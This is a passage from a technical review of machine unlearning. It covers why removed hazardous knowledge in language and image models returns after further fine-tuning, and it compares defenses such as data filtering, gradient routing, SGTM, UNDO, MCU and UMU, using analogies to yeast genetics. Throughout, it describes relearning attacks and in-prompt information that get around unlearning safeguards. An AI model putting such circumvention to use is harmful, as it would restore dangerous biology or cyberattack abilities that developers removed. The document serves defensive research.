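Yoon and colleagues found a likely reason why unlearned names return after a model trains on answers about other authors. A typical answer starts with a stock phrase, "The full name of the author is", and then gives the name. Unlearning raised the model's error more on the phrase than on the name, so the model had mostly lost the opening of its answer. Training on other authors with the same opening restored it, and the model then produced the unlearned name again. When Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the questions before unlearning, the errors on phrase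 and name became more even and the names stopped returning, which supports this explanation.

Form can't be the whole explanation. Yoon and colleagues also repeated an earlier Harry Potter comparison of fine-tuning texts, this time giving each text the same number of training steps. "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much knowledge as descriptions of the characters. All the texts had a similarity of about 0.18 to the target, which could explain why they restored similar amounts, but not why filler restored any.

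### Three explanations

The success of filler text is easiest to understand if the unlearned state is simply unstable. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, describe it as a sharp minimum, a point where the forget loss is low but rises steeply if the weights move a little in some direction. Almost any further training might then move the model out. They tested this by looking for weights θ at which the forget loss stays low even after the worst small change δ:

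minimize over θ: max L_forget(θ + δ), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

To a first approximation, this adds a penalty of ρ‖∇L_forget‖, so it favors weights around which the loss is flat. With or without the penalty, NPO lowered a model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 26%. The mildest retraining on forgotten material raised accuracy to 43% without the penalty and 30% with it. Retraining on more material raised it to 63% without the penalty and 55% with it, so the penalty slowed the return but did not prevent it. Fan and colleagues found that the penalty also helped when the new training texts were news articles or school mathematics.

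Sharpness therefore contributes, but a loss that looks flat does not reliably indicate a stable removal. Fan and colleagues tried four other smoothing techniques, all of which made plots of the loss around the unlearned model much flatter. With the larger amount of retraining material, accuracy still rose to 57–60%, only slightly below the 63% for plain NPO. The plots show the loss along two random directions, and it may be steep along the gradient that retraining follows even if it is flat in most other directions.

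A more specific proposal concerns which part of the representation changes. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most from text to text. A few dominant components account for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these components, and retraining often undid more than 90% of that change. Along the minor components, it undid much less. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the share of the change that retraining reverses:

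share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is the variance along a component, T is the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant. If retraining has reversed 95% of the change along one component, it has reversed only about 3% of the change along a component with a hundredth of the variance. The derivation assumes that the model behaves almost linearly during training and that the retraining texts vary along the same dominant directions as the forgotten texts.

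This pattern alone doesn't show that the dominant components are why knowledge returns. To test this explanation, Xiao and colleagues redirected unlearning into the minor components and ran the held-out test on cybersecurity questions, on which the original model scored 57.6%. After ordinary RMU and retraining, held-out accuracy was 54.6%. Redirecting RMU lowered it only to 53.9%. Another technique, which removes dominant components from the weight updates, lowered it to 50.5%, and the two together lowered it to 43.3%. The combined result gives the explanation some support, but redirecting the unlearning should have helped more by itself if concentration in dominant components were the main weakness.

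The last explanation concerns how training on one text affects another. Every gradient step changes the model's predictions for many texts at once, and two texts are strongly coupled if a step on one has a large effect on the other. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, measure this with

K(a, b) = ∇z(a)ᵀ ∇z(b)

where z stands for the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, and the gradients are taken with respect to the weights. Unlearning may make every answer that contains the forgotten knowledge less likely without changing which of those answers is the most likely. For example, a model that once gave an answer 80% of the time may now give it 1% of the time, but that answer may still be far ahead of other versions. A harmless text that is more strongly coupled to the forgotten answers than to the alternatives can then raise their probability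 without containing them.

Huang and colleagues offer this as a candidate explanation for unlearning. Their own experiments concern behaviors such as refusing harmful requests, which models lost through fine-tuning and then regained faster than they had first learned them. The "Anthony Mark" experiment fits this explanation, because the pair returned more often when the model had seen it together more often. The gradients that Yoon and colleagues compared also fit, because they measure something close to coupling. Coupling can come from shared topic or shared form, so it could account for both kinds of result.

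But Huang and colleagues limit their coupling account to knowledge that a model acquired by fine-tuning, and to methods such as gradient ascent and NPO that act on the model's token probabilities. The account doesn't cover RMU. It also doesn't cover knowledge from the original training, which is the most important case in practice and the one where recovery rates were at least 88%.

### Recovery compared with compensatory evolution

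Compensatory evolution also restores performance after a loss. In the yeast experiments of Szamecz and colleagues, a gene had been deleted, so growth could improve only through changes elsewhere in the genome. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can restore the removed knowledge itself, because the weights it starts from may still contain most of it.

Selection in the yeast experiments also acted only on growth. The closest equivalent in a network is training on something other than the removed concept, as when Kodama and colleagues fine-tuned on the remaining clauses. When the target clause had been unlearned by gradient ascent, this fine-tuning brought it back in nearly half of the networks, although nothing in the training rewarded it. Yeast could not regain a deleted gene as a by-product of growing better.

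The distilled networks are more like the yeast, since they had no old encoding to restore. Training on other clauses never revived the target in formulas without shared variables, and revived it in only 6% of cases with them. Pruned DistilBERT is an intermediate case. Its most responsive neurons had lost their weights, so other neurons had to take over, but the retraining directly rewarded the lost ability. A comparable yeast experiment would select for the missing gene's function rather than for growth.

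Szamecz and colleagues also evolved normal yeast as a control, and the pruning experiment needs a similar one. After retraining, the pruned DistilGPT2 had an F1 score of 0.51, above its score of 0.43 before pruning. Giving an unpruned DistilGPT2 the same extra training would show how much of the gain came from the training alone rather than from recovery.

To distinguish the two processes in larger models, a researcher could fine-tune several copies of an unlearned model on different harmless texts and compare the weight changes in the copies that regain the knowledge. If recovery mainly reverses the unlearning, those changes should share a direction back towards the original weights. If each copy compensates differently, as most of the yeast populations did, the changes should have little in common.

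## Removal designed to withstand further training

Unlearned knowledge comes back easily because the weights still hold most of it. Developers who want a removal to last have tried keeping the knowledge out of the training data, confining it to parts of the model that they can later delete, copying the model's other abilities into new weights, and making the edit harder to reverse. Geneticists have a similar problem when a cell can compensate for a knocked-out gene. To prevent this, they can delete the gene's paralogs too, or choose a mutation that leaves no messenger RNA to trigger transcriptional adaptation.

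### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on hazardous biology. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data.
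2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and rejects those that seem hazardous.

Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. For the main part of training, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged, about 8% of all documents, because they would rather lose harmless text than miss hazardous text.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best of these safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't increase their hazardous knowledge. The researchers also tested the models' abilities outside biology, using 53 of the 57 MMLU subjects and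 several tests of common sense and reading, and found no loss.

A filtered model can still use hazardous information in the prompt. When the researchers added a relevant abstract to each question, the filtered models answered well. One could predict this from the genetic comparison, since yeast that can't make histidine can still grow if the medium contains it. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to give hazardous texts activations at right angles to the original ones, prevented the models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with an abstract in the prompt.

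O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about hazardous biology to the training text. The false information often raised the models' scores on the questions about this subject, perhaps because it taught them enough about the field to guess well.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before releasing the weights. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. One likely reason is that a model can work out many attacks from general programming skill, whereas it needs a source for facts about a particular virus.

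The comparison with *Deep Ignorance* is also loose. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says the model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. If so, removing material from that later training would not affect what the base model had already learned. The hacking score measures the model's ability at release, not how easily further training could restore the rest of that ability.

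### Confining the knowledge so that it can be cut out

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, put the precision of the *Deep Ignorance* data filter at 44% when it catches 98% of hazardous documents, so more than half of what it removes is harmless. When developers choose how strict to make the filter, they have to balance losing useful text against letting hazardous text through.

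Gradient routing keeps all the text but controls which parts of the model learn from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, use it in a method called Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Add new neurons to some layers of an untrained model.
2. Train the model on all the text. On chosen tokens in the forget set, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so that mostly the new ones learn.
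3. Delete the new neurons, and fine-tune briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on children's stories, with stories about forests and trees as the forget set. When they labeled only some of the forest stories, the method removed more than data filtering did. The unlabeled stories trained the whole model as usual, but what it learned from them still went largely into the new neurons, an effect they call absorption. They suggest that once the new neurons can predict the labeled stories, they also help with the unlabeled ones, and the other neurons have little error left to learn from.

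Absorption also reaches related concepts. In another model, Cloud and colleagues confined only the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

DEMix, a competing method in the same experiment, shows what happens without absorption. It gives each layer two separate MLPs, one for forest stories and one for everything else, and only one of them runs on a given text. Unlabeled forest stories went to the MLP for everything else, which therefore learned about forests too. Deleting the forest MLP improved the model's predictions on forest stories unless every forest story was labeled. The second MLP acted like a remaining paralog and, as that comparison predicts, removing one copy failed because another part could do the same job. Gradient routing avoids the problem by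 discouraging the second copy from forming, which geneticists can't do with paralogs that already exist.

Deleting the neurons assigned to a concept can initially damage general performance at least as much as knowledge of that concept. In a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues confined 20 virology-related tokens to 80 MLP neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's error by 1.69 on hazardous biology and 1.94 on general text. The researchers then fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on general text and retrained it on two virology documents. Error remained 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology and 0.03 above it on general text, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 17% and 3%, respectively. The removal was therefore selective only after further training, which also reversed much of the increase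 in error on hazardous biology.

#### Selective gradient masking

Selective gradient masking (SGTM), which the entanglement experiment used to separate biology from other subjects, is a later version of gradient routing. Only the reserved weights in each layer learn from labeled examples of the unwanted subject. SGTM computes all the gradients for these examples, then discards those of the other weights. Gradient routing blocks gradients earlier in the calculation, which disturbs more of the learning and still lets some unwanted knowledge into the other weights. After training with SGTM, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

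To find out what happens to unlabeled examples, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They measured how much Spanish leaked into the unreserved weights:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabeled Spanish tokens

One run left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.965/144, or about 0.7%. With data filtering the leakage is always 100%, because the model trains on every Spanish story that the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, though even the largest of them is tiny by current standards.

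Gradient measurements partly support the absorption explanation. The reserved weights received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English, even with masking switched off. But the unreserved weights received updates of similar size from both languages. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the size of the updates alone doesn't explain the low leakage and that their direction probably matters.

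They next removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. To test how well the removal lasted, they fine-tuned the model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until its error on biology matched that of a model trained normally on everything.

| Model | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
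| Filter that removes biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter that also removes medicine, chemistry and the environment | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The SGTM model needed about two-thirds as many tokens to relearn biology as the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the whole training text. This is strong evidence that little of its biology knowledge survived the deletion. However, SGTM also left the model with slightly worse general knowledge than either filter did, and that alone could slow relearning. Shilov and colleagues also compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general performance. In that comparison, the later part of its relearning curve was about the same as for the filter that removes only biology.

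SGTM needed the equivalent of 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the SGTM model did better than the model trained with the stricter filter and worse than the one trained with the filter that removes only biology. A developer can also keep a copy of the model from before the deletion for trusted users, such as medical researchers. But the developer must choose the unwanted subject before training begins, so SGTM can't be applied to an existing model. Shilov and colleagues also expect SGTM, like filtering, to be vulnerable to information supplied in the prompt.

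### Copying the behavior into new weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation to test whether a model that behaves as if it had never learned something has actually lost that knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained two student models to imitate the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

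The training minimized the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(token) · log[p(token) / q(token)]

Here p is the English-only model's prediction and q is the student's. If p gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51. If the predictions are the same, it is zero. The divergence fell almost to zero for both students, so on this text they behaved like a model that had never learned Korean.

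Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started from the bilingual weights relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The result was the same when the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

Making a model perfectly imitate one that lacks the skill therefore doesn't remove the skill from the original weights, so comparing the two models' answers can't settle whether an unlearning method has worked.

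Developers don't normally have a model that never learned the unwanted skill, so Lee and colleagues trained new networks to imitate unlearned models instead. To make those models unlearn Korean or multiplication, they used gradient ascent plus a retain term, RMU, or MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens. The new networks relearned the skill much more slowly than the unlearned models, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

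The student copies the flaws of the model it imitates. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on addition and subtraction, compared with 1.3% and 80% for MaxEnt. Distillation after RMU was also less resistant to relearning.

#### Partly damaged weights

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, changes every weight to

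new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + αβ × random number

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, UNDO keeps 40% of each weight's old value and adds 0.06 times a random number. It then trains the damaged model to imitate the unlearned model as it was before the damage, until the damaged model regains at least 95% of its performance on retained skills or has gone through the training data once. A larger α slowed relearning of the removed skills but lengthened the repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% as much computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

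The size of the random part made little difference, and leaving it out (β = 0) often worked too. The formula then only shrinks the weights, which destroys no information because dividing them by 1 − α would undo it. In that case, the loss of the unwanted skill must come from the repair, which changes the weights to restore some abilities but does not train the model to restore others.

UNDO's retraining of a damaged model resembles compensatory evolution in yeast, where selection for growth usually restored growth without returning gene activity to normal. If the comparison holds, a damaged model can regain its general performance without regaining the removed skill, and UNDO's results are consistent with this. The comparison is imperfect because the yeast had lost a gene completely, while an UNDO model starts with a weakened version of its old weights. That may be why models with a small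 α, which keep more of those weights, relearned the skill faster.

UNDO also slowed relearning in a more realistic task, removing hazardous knowledge from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. But it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off between lasting removal and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to too little repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. Companies already distill large models into smaller ones to save money, so applying unlearning to the large model first might add little cost.

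### Edits that are harder to reverse in language models

The remaining methods change existing weights and try to make the change last. Minor-component unlearning, or MCU, follows from the finding that retraining mostly reverses changes along the directions in which activations vary most. To avoid those directions, Xiao and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Record the original model's activations on the forget set.
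2. Find their average and the directions in which they vary most. Together, these make up K directions, with K usually between 4 and 32.
3. Subtract the parts of the activations along those K directions before computing the unlearning loss, so that training mainly changes what remains.

Besides RMU, Xiao and colleagues tried MCU with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of MLP layers to be at right angles to their original values. They also combined it with CIR, which removes dominant directions from the weight updates. The table shows accuracy on held-out forgotten questions after retraining on the other forgotten questions. Random guessing gives 25%.

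| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before unlearning | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with both | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from CIR, but MCU adds to it on all three subjects. The combination lowered the MMLU score only slightly, from 65.1% to between 63.8% and 64.7%. Much less knowledge returned after retraining than Deeb and Roger found with earlier methods, but the retraining was far lighter than that in *Deep Ignorance*, which used 305 million tokens.

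Another experiment tested whether the choice of directions matters. On cybersecurity, ignoring the 32 most dominant directions gave 31.6% accuracy after retraining. Ignoring the next 32 gave 36.9% and ignoring 32 random ones gave 37.6%, no better than CIR alone. This is good evidence for the explanation, but the method is sensitive to details. On biology, leaving the average out of the ignored directions raised accuracy after retraining to 35.4%, worse than without MCU.

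MCU is the closest match to choosing an allele (a particular version of a gene) that doesn't trigger compensation. Two complete knockouts of the zebrafish gene *egfl7* differed in how strongly related genes responded. Similarly, these edits all reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing or below, but different amounts of knowledge returned after retraining. The comparison correctly predicts that two equally effective removals can differ in how well they last, but it doesn't predict which will last longer, because retraining needs no trigger like the broken-down RNA in the fish.

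#### Resisting relearning without resisting all learning

A model can also resist relearning because it has become bad at learning anything. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, designed update-matched unlearning (UMU) to avoid this. It starts from a model that has already unlearned something and rehearses the relearning:

1. Copy the current model, fine-tune the copy on the forgotten answers, and record the change Δ in its weights.
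2. Add Δ both to the model and to a frozen copy of the original unlearned model, the reference.
3. Train the model so that it still fails on the forget set after the change, while matching the changed reference on the retain set.
4. Repeat this, save several versions, and choose one partly by how well it learns a new task in a short trial.

With θ for the model's weights and θ₀ for the reference's, the loss is

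L = L_forget(θ + Δ) + λ · KL(θ₀ + Δ ‖ θ + Δ)

where KL compares the two models' predictions on the retain set. The important choice is to add Δ to the reference too. Suppose that fine-tuning raises the probability of some harmless answer from 0.3 to 0.5. A reference without the change would still say 0.3, so the loss would penalize the model for learning. The matched reference also gives 0.5, and the penalty disappears.

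Li and colleagues compared the two choices on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned invented authors from TOFU by gradient ascent with a retain term. The middle column shows how much of the forgotten answers returned, measured by overlap with the correct wording. The last column shows accuracy at sorting news articles after training on that task.

| Defense | Forgotten answers after retraining | News sorting |
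|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 82.0% |
| Unchanged reference, λ = 1 | 23.9 | 78.9% |
| Matched reference, λ = 1 | 25.0 | 85.2% |
| Unchanged reference, λ = 3 | 9.7 | 74.4% |
| Matched reference, λ = 3 | 11.3 | 84.6% |

The defense reduced the return of forgotten answers by a similar amount with either reference. With the unchanged reference, though, the model also became worse at learning to sort news, and a test that measured only relearning would have missed this damage. A geneticist who selected yeast that failed to recover from a deletion could likewise end up choosing cells that adapt poorly to everything.

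Across three unlearning methods, two sets of facts and two models, UMU lowered the recovery of forgotten answers by an average of 28.8 points when retraining used 10% of the forget set and 32.0 points when it used 30%. But the TOFU forget set has only 40 questions, so 10% is at most four. After RMU, the score on TOFU with Llama fell from 88 to 52, so much of the wording still came back. UMU also trains the model to fail after rehearsed changes, which isn't the same as removing the knowledge, so an attacker who uses a different kind of training might recover more.

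### Edits that are harder to reverse in image models

Projected gradient unlearning adds a short round of training to an image model that has already undergone erasure. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, apply it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in about six minutes:

1. Run the model on prompts for a few retained concepts and record the activations that enter each layer.
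2. Find the main directions of these activations in each layer, enough to account for a chosen share γ of their total variation.
3. Train for 100 more steps towards ESD's target, but subtract the part of each gradient that acts on those directions.

For models that didn't use ESD, the extra training uses ordinary denoising on the retained prompts. Aladawi and colleagues tested the result by fine-tuning each model on ten other concepts in turn, and judged revival by the same criterion as George and colleagues.

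| Erased model | Concept | Without the extra training | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | Van Gogh's style | Revived at stage 6 | Not revived |
| ESD-u | Golf ball | Revived at stage 1 | Revived at stage 4 |
| ESD-x | Golf ball | Revived at stage 4 | Revived at stage 4 |
| Receler | Golf ball | Not revived | Not revived |

The Van Gogh style still appeared in up to 28.6% of pictures, down from 71.4% but close to the criterion's 30% threshold. The method also can't fix an erasure that has already failed. The UCE model still drew golf balls in 80% of pictures before the fine-tuning began, and the extra training didn't help.

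Aladawi and colleagues argue that the projection blocks the directions that would bring the concept back. But the projection applies only during the 100 extra steps, and anyone who fine-tunes the model later can change the weights in any direction. The extra ESD training may account for some of the improvement. Even with the weakest projection they tried (γ = 0.3), Van Gogh's style returned at stage 8 instead of stage 6. A run with no projection would show how much the projection contributes. Their tables also don't report how well the models draw other concepts, so the side effects of this protection are unclear.

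The choice of retained concepts did matter for golf balls. Retaining concepts that look similar, such as pearls, eggs and ping-pong balls, delayed the golf ball's return to stage 4, while retaining other sports balls delayed it only to stage 2. Meta-Unlearning, a rival method that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, prevented the return completely. It did slightly worse on Van Gogh, whose style returned at stage 7. The method took about two hours.

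Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, propose changing the erasure target. They argue that existing methods leave a model in an unstable state, because the erasure loss never settles at a minimum while the retain loss keeps the weights close to their original values. Their method, DiMUM, trains the model to memorize specific alternative images for the unwanted prompt, so that training has a minimum to reach. They report that it resists fine-tuning better than existing methods and preserves more of the model's other abilities.
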